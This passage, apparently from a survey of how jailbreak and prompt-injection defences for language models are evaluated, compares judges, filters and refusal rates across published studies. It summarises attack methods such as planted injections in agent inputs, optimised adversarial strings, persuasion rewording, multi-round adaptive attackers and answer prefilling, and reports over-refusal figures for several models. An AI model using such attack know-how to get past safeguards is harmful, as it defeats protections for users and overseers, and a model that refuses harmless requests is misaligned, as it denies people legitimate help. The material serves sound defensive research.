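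These calculations are only illustrations, because the miss rate depends on the mix of answers, and the sample's mix differed from that of a real test. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, which supplied 400 of the 600 answers, FAR.AI selected roughly equal numbers that the judge had counted as successes and rejected. Such a sample is better for measuring how often each verdict is right. About 97% of the answers that the judge counted as successes were real ones, and so were about 28% of those it rejected. If the same shares applied to an attack that scored 73%, its true success rate would be about 78%, not 95%. Under both methods, some jailbreaks just below the bar appear to belong above it, but the estimates of how effective they were differ.

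Undercounting does not necessarily change the ranking. The judge missed 24.7% of successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3. These rates are close enough to have little effect on a comparison of those two models. False positives were rare, so most of the jailbreaks FAR.AI found are probably real. A more accurate judge would mainly have raised the totals for the two models that already looked weak.

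The evidence is weaker for the models that looked strong. FAR.AI checked 100 random answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the final labels contained no successful jailbreaks for either, so it couldn't measure how many the judge would miss. Reviewers initially labelled five of GPT-5.5's answers as successes, all of which the judge had rejected, but changed all five labels on a second look. Of the four models on the leaderboard, FAR.AI checked the judge only on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and not on any from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5.

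If people find no successes in a random check of 100 answers, the true share is probably below about 3%, so the judge is unlikely to have overlooked many successes on the two earlier models. But a few of the 1,500 combinations that FAR.AI tried could still have worked, and the judge could have missed a larger share of successes on the newer models.

### Remedies and their limits

Some of these problems disappear if testers explain what they are measuring. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing down the threat model and exactly what quantity the test will estimate before running it, and choosing requests that would clearly count as violations if the model answered them. They also recommend comparing any attack that makes many tries with plain requests repeated just as often. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets, so that readers can compare two systems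 at the same budget. Testers need to keep a record of every attempt, because a published total usually can't be converted from one way of counting to another.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a method that can partly replace running a large number of tries. It treats the chance of success as an unknown with its own probability distribution and uses that distribution to estimate the success rate after N tries. The estimate needs several tries per request, because one success doesn't show whether a request always works or just happened to work once.

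Researchers need to check judges on each system and each kind of attack. Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new attack or defence should read about 100 answers by hand, which is feasible and can reveal a judge that often raises false alarms. But as FAR.AI's check of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 showed, 100 answers from a strong model may include no successful attacks, and then they can't show whether the judge misses any.

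If the error rates are known, the formula for the expected rate can be turned round to recover the true one:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. In the earlier example, it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the first system and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the second, so the false difference disappears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from human-labelled answers and reporting a confidence interval with the corrected figure.

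*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction works only if the judge is better than guessing. If the judge is only slightly better, its TPR and FPR are close together, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result then becomes unstable. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate would shift the corrected rate by ten points. Measuring the judge's errors on one model and applying the correction to others also assumes that the errors are the same for every model, which Chouldechova and colleagues question.

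A reported rate of zero is the hardest to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. When such a judge finds no failures, only human labels, not the formula, can show how many it missed. If a strong defence allowed one real success per thousand answers, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 answers to find 50 successes on which to test the judge.

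## Does the ranking of defences change when attackers adapt?

A fixed attack suite can understate every attack success rate and still rank defences correctly. If adaptation adds 30 percentage points to every rate, the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only when adaptation helps the attacker much more against one defence than against another. For example, if 5% of fixed attacks get past defence A and 10% get past defence B, A falls behind B only if adaptation adds over 5 points more to A's rate than to B's.

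To find out whether this happens, researchers have to test the same defences on the same tasks, with the same judge, under both kinds of attack. They can then compare the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of defences and d is the difference between a defence's two ranks. Identical orders give ρ = 1 and opposite orders give ρ = −1. When n is small, a high value can easily arise by chance. Four defences have only 24 possible orders, and a random order would give ρ of 0.8 or more one time in six.

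### Eight defences against prompt injection

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on an agent built on the open model Vicuna-7B, and six of them on one built on Llama 3 8B. They used 100 test cases. In half, the planted instruction was to do direct harm, such as by making a payment, and in the other half it was to steal the user's data.

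The attackers first planted the instructions in plain words. They then added a string of characters calculated from the agent's weights, and recalculated it for each case and each defence. If the defence included a detector, the string also had to get past it.

Without a defence, the plain instructions succeeded in 56% of cases on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Defences lowered these rates to an average of about 36% and 4%. The tailored attacks raised the averages to about 79% and 72%, and succeeded more than half the time against every defence. The ranking partly held on Vicuna. Adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of resisted attacks, was among the three strongest defences against plain instructions, with 12% of attempts succeeding. It also did better than the other defences tested with the same tailored method.

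This comparison changes the type of attack as well as adapting it, which is unfair to two of the defences. Perplexity filtering and paraphrasing, which rewrites incoming text, are both meant to stop strings of odd characters, so neither has anything to catch in a plain instruction. For these two, Zhan and colleagues also tried strings calculated against the undefended agent, which gives a fixed attack of the same type:

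| Agent | Defence | String calculated without the defence | String tailored to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Perplexity filter | 24% | 76% |
| Vicuna-7B | Paraphrasing | 53% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | Perplexity filter | 22% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | Paraphrasing | 8% | 54% |

The two defences kept the same order on both agents when attackers adapted, so ρ = 1 each time. But with two defences ρ can only be 1 or −1, and if the order were random, it would be 1 on both agents a quarter of the time. The shrinking gaps are more informative. The filter's lead on Vicuna fell from 29 points to 3, and the paraphraser's lead on Llama fell from 14 points to 7. Each rate comes from 100 cases, so chance could easily explain the remaining gaps.

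### Where the order held and where it broke

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compares four set-ups on two open models. The first has no defence. The second, the self-reminder, adds a safety note after the user's message. The third, spotlighting, marks the message as data the model should not obey. The fourth, the layered defence, combines the self-reminder with spotlighting and has the model check its own answer in a separate conversation.

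The fixed test used each of 300 HarmBench requests once. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote up to ten prompts per request, revising the prompt after each failure.

| Set-up | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
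| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Qwen, the defences rank in the same order under fixed and adaptive attacks (ρ = 1), but on Llama the self-reminder and spotlighting swap places (ρ = 0.8). These two were only one point apart in the fixed test, a gap well within chance, so that test showed a tie, although Bayoumi and colleagues describe it as a wrong ordering. A buyer who relied on it might have picked the defence that was about twice as easy to beat once attackers adapted.

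Most of the rise in attack success on Qwen came from having more tries. In a sample of 100 requests, the fixed test's attacks succeeded on 33 with no defence and 11 with the layered defence. An attacker who learned only that each attempt had failed succeeded on 70 and 41, and one who could read the model's replies succeeded on 72 and 48. A fixed suite with ten varied prompts per request might therefore have revealed much of the weakness without any adaptation.

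*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested ten defences against prompt injection and found a clearer change in order. The fixed test used one handwritten attack. In the adaptive test, a language model wrote an injection, received a count of how many of a group of user tasks it had hijacked, and tried to improve it, for six rounds. The table shows four of the defences, and each cell gives the rate in the fixed test followed by the rate in the adaptive test. AgentDyn is a newer set of agent tasks, more open-ended than AgentDojo's.

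| Defence | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% → 28.0% | 6.6% → 14.8% | 6.8% → 13.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% → 6.4% | 3.6% → 7.7% | 2.9% → 5.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% → 15.4% | 8.2% → 19.1% | 6.4% → 8.6% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% → 33.4% | 21.4% → 36.6% | 26.4% → 32.3% |
| Rank correlation | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking doesn't change on AgentDyn. It changes on AgentDojo because PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time but fell to third place once the attacker adapted. PIGuard held up better on AgentDojo when the agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack success rate again started at 0.0%, but it rose only to 4.6% under the adaptive attack, which kept PIGuard ahead of DRIFT at 9.0%.

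DRIFT uses a second language model to check whether the agent's actions fit the user's task. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed their attacks against a version of DRIFT with a cheaper checking model than the one in the final test. This gave DRIFT an advantage, because attacks developed against the final version might have succeeded more often. Even so, the attacks' success rate against DRIFT would have to more than quadruple before DRIFT ranked below PIGuard.

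Fixed testing looks poor in these studies because the fixed tests were so narrow, consisting of a single injection or a harmful request sent once in its original wording. None of the studies compared adaptive attacks with a broad suite such as HarmBench's 18 attacks. That comparison would be a much better test of whether fixed suites rank defences correctly.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences against several fixed attacks and six adaptive methods. On one model, the highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had picked from the vulnerable cases, so the choice of cases could explain part of the rise and any change in the ranking.

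### From one round to fifteen

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) compared how well three commercial models defend AI agents without any added filter. In each of 21 scenarios, the attacker controls part of what the agent reads and tries to make it break a rule. In one, a coding assistant has to keep an earlier user's password secret. In another, an assistant summarising reviews of a scientific paper has to ignore a forged instruction to accept it. The attacker is a language model that gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds.

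Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, five times per scenario and pairing, for a total of 945 contests:

| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The ranking didn't change, but the first round gave little basis for one. Gemini's 1.0% rate came from three of 315 contests, and the other two models were tied at zero. After 15 rounds, Gemini was clearly the weakest. The gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 was still small enough to be chance, and it depended on the scoring rule. When Jain and colleagues counted forbidden information anywhere in the output, including inside refusals, Claude's rate rose to 15.2% and GPT-5.4's to only 10.8%.

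The overall rates also hide large differences between scenarios. In a repeat with 60 contests per defender, attackers got the password from Claude in 50% of contests, from GPT-5.4 in 10% and from Gemini in 5%. The forged instruction fooled Gemini in 43%, GPT-5.4 in 2% and Claude in none. Across the 21 scenarios, Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was only 0.13. Small samples probably explain some of this disagreement, but not the contrast between the password and the forged instruction, which reappeared in the larger repeat. A different mix of scenarios could therefore change the overall ranking even if the attackers were equally adaptive.

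Attackers did much better when they could remember earlier rounds. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with no memory won none, although both had 15 tries. This seems to contradict Bayoumi and colleagues' finding that extra tries matter more than feedback, but their attacker without feedback still knew that its earlier attempts had failed. The attacker without memory in *Adaptive Adversaries* started from nothing each time and may have repeated itself.

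### An expert with the same techniques

FAR.AI's leaderboard also seems to support fixed suites. Of the 500 combinations its red-teamer put together, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and 231 (46%) were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the random combinations, the rates were 6.3% for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Timm and colleagues also compared average success rates across ten pairs, matching each of the two weaker models with each of the five domains. The rank correlation between random and expert-guided attacks was 0.93. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but more effectively.

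This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the expert red-teamer didn't adapt the attacks to each model. The expert drew on the same techniques as the random search, used each way of framing a request equally often, and chose the rest from experience of what usually works. All the models then faced the same 500 combinations. The correlation therefore compares two fixed sets of attacks, the second of which was built by one person. It also covers only two models, so much of it reflects which domains each model defends worst.

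The comparison does not rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, since both scored zero on both sets. Timm and colleagues expect attacks that search against a live target to be most useful on models like these, where fixed attacks stop making progress. This suggests that testers can use a fixed suite to identify systems with obvious weaknesses and save adaptive attacks, which take more resources, for systems where fixed attacks rarely or never succeed.

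### Overfitting to published attacks

A defence overfits when it learns to recognise particular published attacks instead of the harm they lead to. A developer can cause this without being dishonest, by blocking prompts that are spreading online, training a model on whatever attack examples are available, or keeping the version of a filter that scores best on a public benchmark. Each step improves the score on known attacks but may do little against new ones.

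Timm et al. expected developers to have patched widely shared prompts, so they mostly reworded the techniques instead of copying the prompts. He et al. blame the failures of trained prompt-injection defences partly on training examples built from a handful of handwritten templates. To train their own defence, RETA, they rewarded an attacker model for finding approaches unlike those already collected. They also trained the agent to check each action against the user's task. Each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA less than 10% of the time, although this was the inventors' own test.

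Overfitting can change a ranking because developers don't all overfit to the same extent. A stored collection of attacks can also favour some models, depending on which models the attacks were originally found on. Jain and colleagues saved the attackers' messages from 62 successful contests and replayed them three times against each model. The messages worked in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% of trials on the others. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks found on Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A suite built from attacks on Gemini would therefore make GPT-5.4 look very strong. Bayoumi and colleagues found that only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also beat Llama with the same defence.

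### Hidden, renewed and freshly built tests

One remedy is to keep the test scenarios secret. In a public competition run by Jain and colleagues, participants built attackers and defenders using ten published scenarios, and the organisers scored them on 21 others, so memorising the published ones would have helped little. Every entry used the same underlying model, yet success rates against different defenders varied by up to 26.5 points. The instructions and software around a model can evidently matter a great deal.

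While a test is secret, however, outsiders can't rerun it or check whether its requests and scoring rules make sense. Jain and colleagues have since published the 21 scenarios, which lets outsiders do both but also allows developers to train on them. A secret test of a commercial model also becomes less secret with use, because the tester has to send the prompts to the developer's servers.

Another remedy is to renew the suite regularly, as FAR.AI plans to do with its leaderboard and its Minimal Standard. Renewal limits how long developers can benefit from patching known attacks. But results from different versions are not directly comparable, since a lower attack success rate on a new version could mean either a stronger defence or an easier test. Testers can tell which is the case by also running the new version on older models, if the developers still offer them unchanged.

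The third option is to build new attacks for every test, as *AutoDojo* does, so developers can't patch the injections in advance. Other researchers can repeat the procedure but won't get the same attacks, so it matters whether they would get similar success rates. The evidence so far is encouraging. With three different language models writing the injections, the success rate against PIGuard ranged from 24.9% to 28.0%. The rate was 26.0% after two rounds of improvement and 30.8% after twelve. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their adaptive attack on 100 requests, with and without the layered defence, the totals did not change, although about a quarter of the individual requests had a different outcome.

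Building new attacks takes more computing time than replaying old ones, but the amount can be manageable. The eight adaptive runs by Bayoumi and colleagues took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card. Attacks that depend on a commercial model are harder to repeat, because its owner may change or withdraw it. Testers can publish the finished attacks so that others can check how the judge scored them. Replaying those attacks won't fully reproduce the result, though. In the test by Jain and colleagues, a third of the replays failed even on the model the attacks had originally beaten.

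## Comparing filters at an equal rate of false alarms

A filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low attack success rate means little without the filter's false-alarm rate. Developers can lower either rate by letting the other rise, so one filter may look stronger than another only because its developers set it more strictly.

### Thresholds

A filter's threshold is the score above which it blocks a request. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. To set a filter to a chosen false-alarm rate, a tester runs it on a sample of legitimate requests and sorts the scores. With 1,000 requests and a target of 1%, the tester sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, so that the filter blocks ten requests.

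Each threshold gives a false-alarm rate and a share of attacks caught. Plotting the share caught against the false-alarm rate for every threshold produces a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. If one filter's curve lies above another's everywhere, that filter is better at every false-alarm rate. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how many false alarms the service can accept.

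Suppose filter A catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and filter B catches 85% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If A's developer raises its threshold until it also blocks only 0.5% of legitimate requests, A catches 70% of attacks, fewer than B. The table applies these rates to a service that receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful.

| Filter | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful share of blocked requests |
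|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 95 | about 50,000 | 1 in 527 |
| A | 0.5% | 70 | about 5,000 | 1 in 72 |
| B | 0.5% | 85 | about 5,000 | 1 in 60 |

Choosing A at 5% over B would stop ten more attacks a day and block about 45,000 more legitimate requests, or 4,500 for each extra attack stopped. A developer might accept that for questions about nerve agents but not for questions about picking locks. Someone who sends 20 legitimate requests a day would be blocked about once a day at 5% and once every ten days at 0.5%.

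The example doesn't show which filter is better at a 5% false-alarm rate, because nobody has measured B at that rate. B would catch at least 85% of attacks there, and might catch more than 95%.

Real detectors do change places in this way. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested several detectors on 12 families of published attacks. One of them, MTK, compares a model's activations with those for stored examples of harmless and harmful requests. Another is a linear probe. The table gives the average share of attacks caught on two of the four models tested:

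| Protected model | Detector | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MTK | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Linear probe | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | MTK | 16.0% | 60.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Linear probe | 28.6% | 50.6% |

On Llama and Mistral, MTK led at the 5% false-alarm setting and the probe led at 1%. The Llama comparison is fairer because both detectors blocked about 3% of fresh requests at the 5% setting. On Mistral, MTK blocked 4.8% and the probe 2.8%, which accounts for some of MTK's lead there. On each of the other two models, the same detector led at both settings.

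Many studies reduce the curve to the area under it, known as AUROC. This is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random legitimate request, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. MTK's average AUROC on Llama 3 was 0.962, yet it caught only 17.4% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. A detector can have a high AUROC because it performs well at false-alarm rates of 30% or 60%, which no service would tolerate.

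Even a small mismatch in the false-alarm rate can change the result. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of one attack family when its actual rate was 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. Two testers could both describe their setting as "about 5%" and reach opposite conclusions about MTK.

### Six open classifiers at 15%

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, compared six openly available classifiers at the same false-alarm rate. Each classifier checked both the requests to the open model Qwen3-14B and the model's answers. Four (Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4, and WildGuard) were trained for this job. The other two, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, are general chat models. The researchers prompted them with instructions and a few worked examples to answer "yes" or "no" on whether a text was dangerous, and used the probability of "yes"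 as the score.

McKenzie and colleagues used 4,000 queries to set the thresholds so that each pair of filters blocked 15% of harmless requests, with the input and output filters contributing about equally. They then ran three fixed attacks. PAP rewords a request using persuasion techniques, ReNeLLM rewrites it and places it inside a template, and Best-of-N makes random changes to the text. Each attack had many tries per request and succeeded if any one of them worked. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a set of 313 on a wide range of topics, and ClearHarm, a set of requests about severe harms that have no innocent use. The table shows attack success rates.

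| Filter | StrongREJECT: PAP | StrongREJECT: ReNeLLM | StrongREJECT: Best-of-N | ClearHarm: PAP | ClearHarm: ReNeLLM | ClearHarm: Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 76% | 25% | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Gemma 2, prompted | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 2% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3, prompted | 33% | 20% | 3% | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 4% | 0% | 64% | 100% | 4% |
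| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 1% | 0% | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 0% | 0% | 84% | 28% | 4% |

The prompted Gemma 2 was best or joint best on all six tests. It beat ShieldGemma every time, although Google made ShieldGemma by training Gemma 2 further for this task. On four of the tests the gap was only one or two points, so most of the evidence comes from PAP.

The ranking of the other filters depended on which set of requests was used. Against PAP, ShieldGemma did better than the prompted Qwen3 on StrongREJECT and worse on ClearHarm. When ReNeLLM disguised the requests, WildGuard let through 4% of those from StrongREJECT but all of those from ClearHarm. This is worrying because ClearHarm contains the requests a developer would most want to stop.

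The equal false-alarm rate makes this a much fairer comparison than one based on each product's default settings. But McKenzie and colleagues describe 15% as impractically high for most uses, and they didn't repeat the test at a lower rate. The prompted Gemma 2 reached 15% with very low thresholds. It blocked a request if the probability of "yes" was above about 5%, and an answer if it was above about 1%. A service that could accept only 0.5% false alarms would have to raise both thresholds, and some of the attacks might then get through. The team also wrote the prompt for the winning filter and chose worked examples about dangerous chemicals, which are close to the subject of ClearHarm.

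All three attacks were also fixed in advance. McKenzie and colleagues later designed an attack for the layered system, and it succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests. The zeros in the table don't guarantee robustness, and neither did the low scores of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks.

### Models without a threshold

A developer can't directly set the false-alarm rate of a model's trained refusals to 0.5%. Testers therefore can't match two models' false-alarm rates in advance, but they can measure both kinds of error and report them together. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) did this for 26 models in *FORTRESS*.

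Experienced red-teamers at Scale AI wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a modern version of a famous 1950 robbery, including how the robbers disable the security systems, and the harmless one asks only for an account of the event. Each harmful prompt has its own four to seven yes-or-no questions about dangerous details in the answer. Three language models vote on these, and the average share of "yes" verdicts is the tested model's risk score. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the tested model refuses, and lower is better for both scores.

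| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.0 | 1.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet would rank first on risk alone, but it refused more than one in five harmless prompts. Its risk score was about a third lower than o1's, and it refused four times as many harmless prompts. Which of the two is better depends on how bad it is to refuse a harmless prompt. Some pairs can be ranked without making that judgement. For example, Llama 3.1 70B had a lower risk score than Gemini 2.5 Pro and refused about the same number of harmless prompts (six of the 500, against seven).

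Over-refusal also helps explain changes between model versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused far fewer harmless prompts than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had a much higher risk score. A test with only harmful prompts would have shown the loss of safety but not the drop in over-refusal.

These models have since been superseded. The prompts are fixed, single messages, so the risk scores don't cover longer conversations. The set of harmless prompts is also too small for comparing the best filters, because one refusal in 500 is 0.2%, several times the rate at which some production systems now block traffic.

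### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic's first paper on Constitutional Classifiers is best known for two results, which come from different systems. Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on one system without finding a universal jailbreak, and the classifiers in the other increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

The version that the red-teamers attacked refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version, aimed only at chemical weapons, and ran it on 5,000 real conversations. It caused 19 additional refusals, which is the 0.38% figure, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. These tests are good evidence, but of a different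 kind from the thousands of hours that people spent attacking the earlier version.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness, refusals and compute use on the same four systems. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost | Vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Refusals on real traffic |
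|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper contrasts the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which would be a reduction of almost nine-tenths. But the paper's rebuilt version of the previous generation had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so on the closest comparison refusals fell by about a third. The advertised 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The reduction relative to the previous generation is still very large, at about 29-fold.

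The evidence on robustness is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. The rate per query was about a quarter of the previous generation's. But if the two systems were equally easy to break, the final system would have so few of the 14 vulnerabilities by chance about 15% of the time. It also refused slightly more traffic than the two-stage system, so these figures don't establish that it is better on both robustness and refusals. Its clearest advantage is that it costs less to run.

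Those hours aren't comparable with the 3,000 or more in the first paper, because a system that refuses 44% of traffic should be harder to break than one that refuses 0.05%. Participants also differ in skill. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that the programme's participants had missed.

Both papers count an answer as harmful if it scores at least half as high as the unguarded model's answer, and this threshold strongly affects the results. In the first round of red-teaming, nine reports had answers to more than six of the ten questions that met this threshold, but no report had more than five answers as detailed as the unguarded model's. Some participants also gained points by getting the model to write very long answers, so the rule can count padding as a success even when the judge makes no mistakes.

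### Whose legitimate requests

A false-alarm rate depends on which legitimate requests the tester uses. Tehabsim and colleagues set their detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate on Dolly, a curated collection of ordinary instructions, then ran them on messages that real users had sent to chatbots. The rate for one detector, MTK, rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it protected. On Mistral, the rates for the five detectors ranged from 2.6% to 30.4%, although all five had been set to 5% on Dolly.

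Changing the data used to set the thresholds can also reverse a ranking. On Llama 2, with thresholds based on Dolly, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks and the linear probe caught 95.4%. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds using real users' messages, MTK caught 57.0% and the probe caught 70.5%.

Real traffic is therefore a better basis for comparison than a curated set, but an average over all traffic can hide a high false-alarm rate for a small group of users. Suppose toxicologists send one in every 500 requests, and a filter blocks a quarter of theirs and nobody else's. Its overall false-alarm rate is only 0.05%, but it makes the system nearly useless to toxicologists. Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues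 found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did.

Testers can deal with this by setting more than one limit. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that allowed at most 0.5% additional refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, and at most 5% each on its single messages and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. Using only OR-Bench would overstate how often most users are wrongly refused, while using only WildChat would understate it for people whose harmless work involves requests like those in OR-Bench.

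Some of the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's final system flagged may have been real attacks, so its false-alarm rate could be lower than its refusal rate. To measure the false-alarm rate, somebody has to read the flagged conversations and decide which were legitimate.

### The filter or the whole system

A company that wants to add a filter to its own model needs to know how filters compare. But an attacker faces the filter and the model together, and the filter that performs best alone may not make the best combination. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 attacks by itself. Filter X catches 90 of the 100, but only 10 of the 20 that the model would have answered. Filter Y catches 60, including 18 of those 20. X catches more attacks when the filters are tested alone, but when each is combined with the model, 10 attacks get through with X and only 2 with Y.

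The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on what a system does with the exchanges it flags. Users would not tolerate a filter that blocked 5.5% of traffic, but the probe in Anthropic's final system can flag that much because it only passes those exchanges to a second classifier. The rate itself can change with when a filter runs. Xunguang Wang, Zhenlan Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, found that WildGuard wrongly blocked more than 10% of OR-Bench requests when it ran before the model answered, but less than 5% when it ran afterwards.

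*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025) argues for testing whole systems, including the people and monitoring around a product. Many harmful projects require help over many messages, so a developer doesn't have to block the first message. It can watch for suspicious patterns, ban the user and patch the weakness before others exploit it. Immediate blocking is essential only where a single answer could do great damage. A developer with good monitoring could therefore set its filter less strictly, raise fewer false alarms and still prevent as much harm. Comparing filters alone would rank that developer too low.

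Wang, Knight and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing each safeguard separately as well, because a strong layer can hide a weak one. If a filter and a model's trained refusals stop and miss the same attacks, the second layer may add nothing. Sharma and colleagues tested their layers one at a time on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. The attack success rate was about 16% without safety training and 14% with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the protection came from the classifiers, although this was the version that refused 44% of traffic.

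The fairest way to choose between filters is to test each one around the same model, adjusted so that every combination of filter and model has the same false-alarm rate. A test for choosing between services has to include whatever each developer runs, so the harm to legitimate users includes wrongful bans. Losing an account is much worse for a researcher than losing one answer, but none of these studies measured how often wrongful bans happen.

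## What if attackers have different access to each defence?

Attackers can have different access to two filters even when both are set to the same false-alarm rate. Anyone can download an open classifier such as Llama Guard and study its weights, but outsiders can use a commercial filter only through its developer's service. If attacks succeed 60% of the time against the open classifier and 30% against the commercial one, the commercial filter may be stronger, or its attackers may have had less access.

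### What a service exposes

The three levels of access that Nasr and colleagues distinguish (weights, numerical scores and final outputs) leave out several features that can matter just as much:

| Feature | Effect on an attack | Where attackers meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The attacker can calculate changes to an input, remove trained refusals and practise in private | Open-weight models and open classifiers |
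| Token probabilities | They show whether a change made a harmful answer more likely, even if the model still refused | Open-weight models and some commercial services |
| Classifier scores | They separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt | Open classifiers |
| Block signal | It shows whether an attempt got past the filter | Services that report a block |
| Control of the system prompt | The attacker can replace the standing instructions | Open-weight models and many services for programmers |
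| Control of the answer's opening | The model may continue a harmful answer that it would have refused to start | Open-weight models and older Claude models |
| Fine-tuning | The attacker can train refusals away | Open-weight models and some commercial services |
| Account bans | They interrupt the attack and limit the number of tries | Commercial services |

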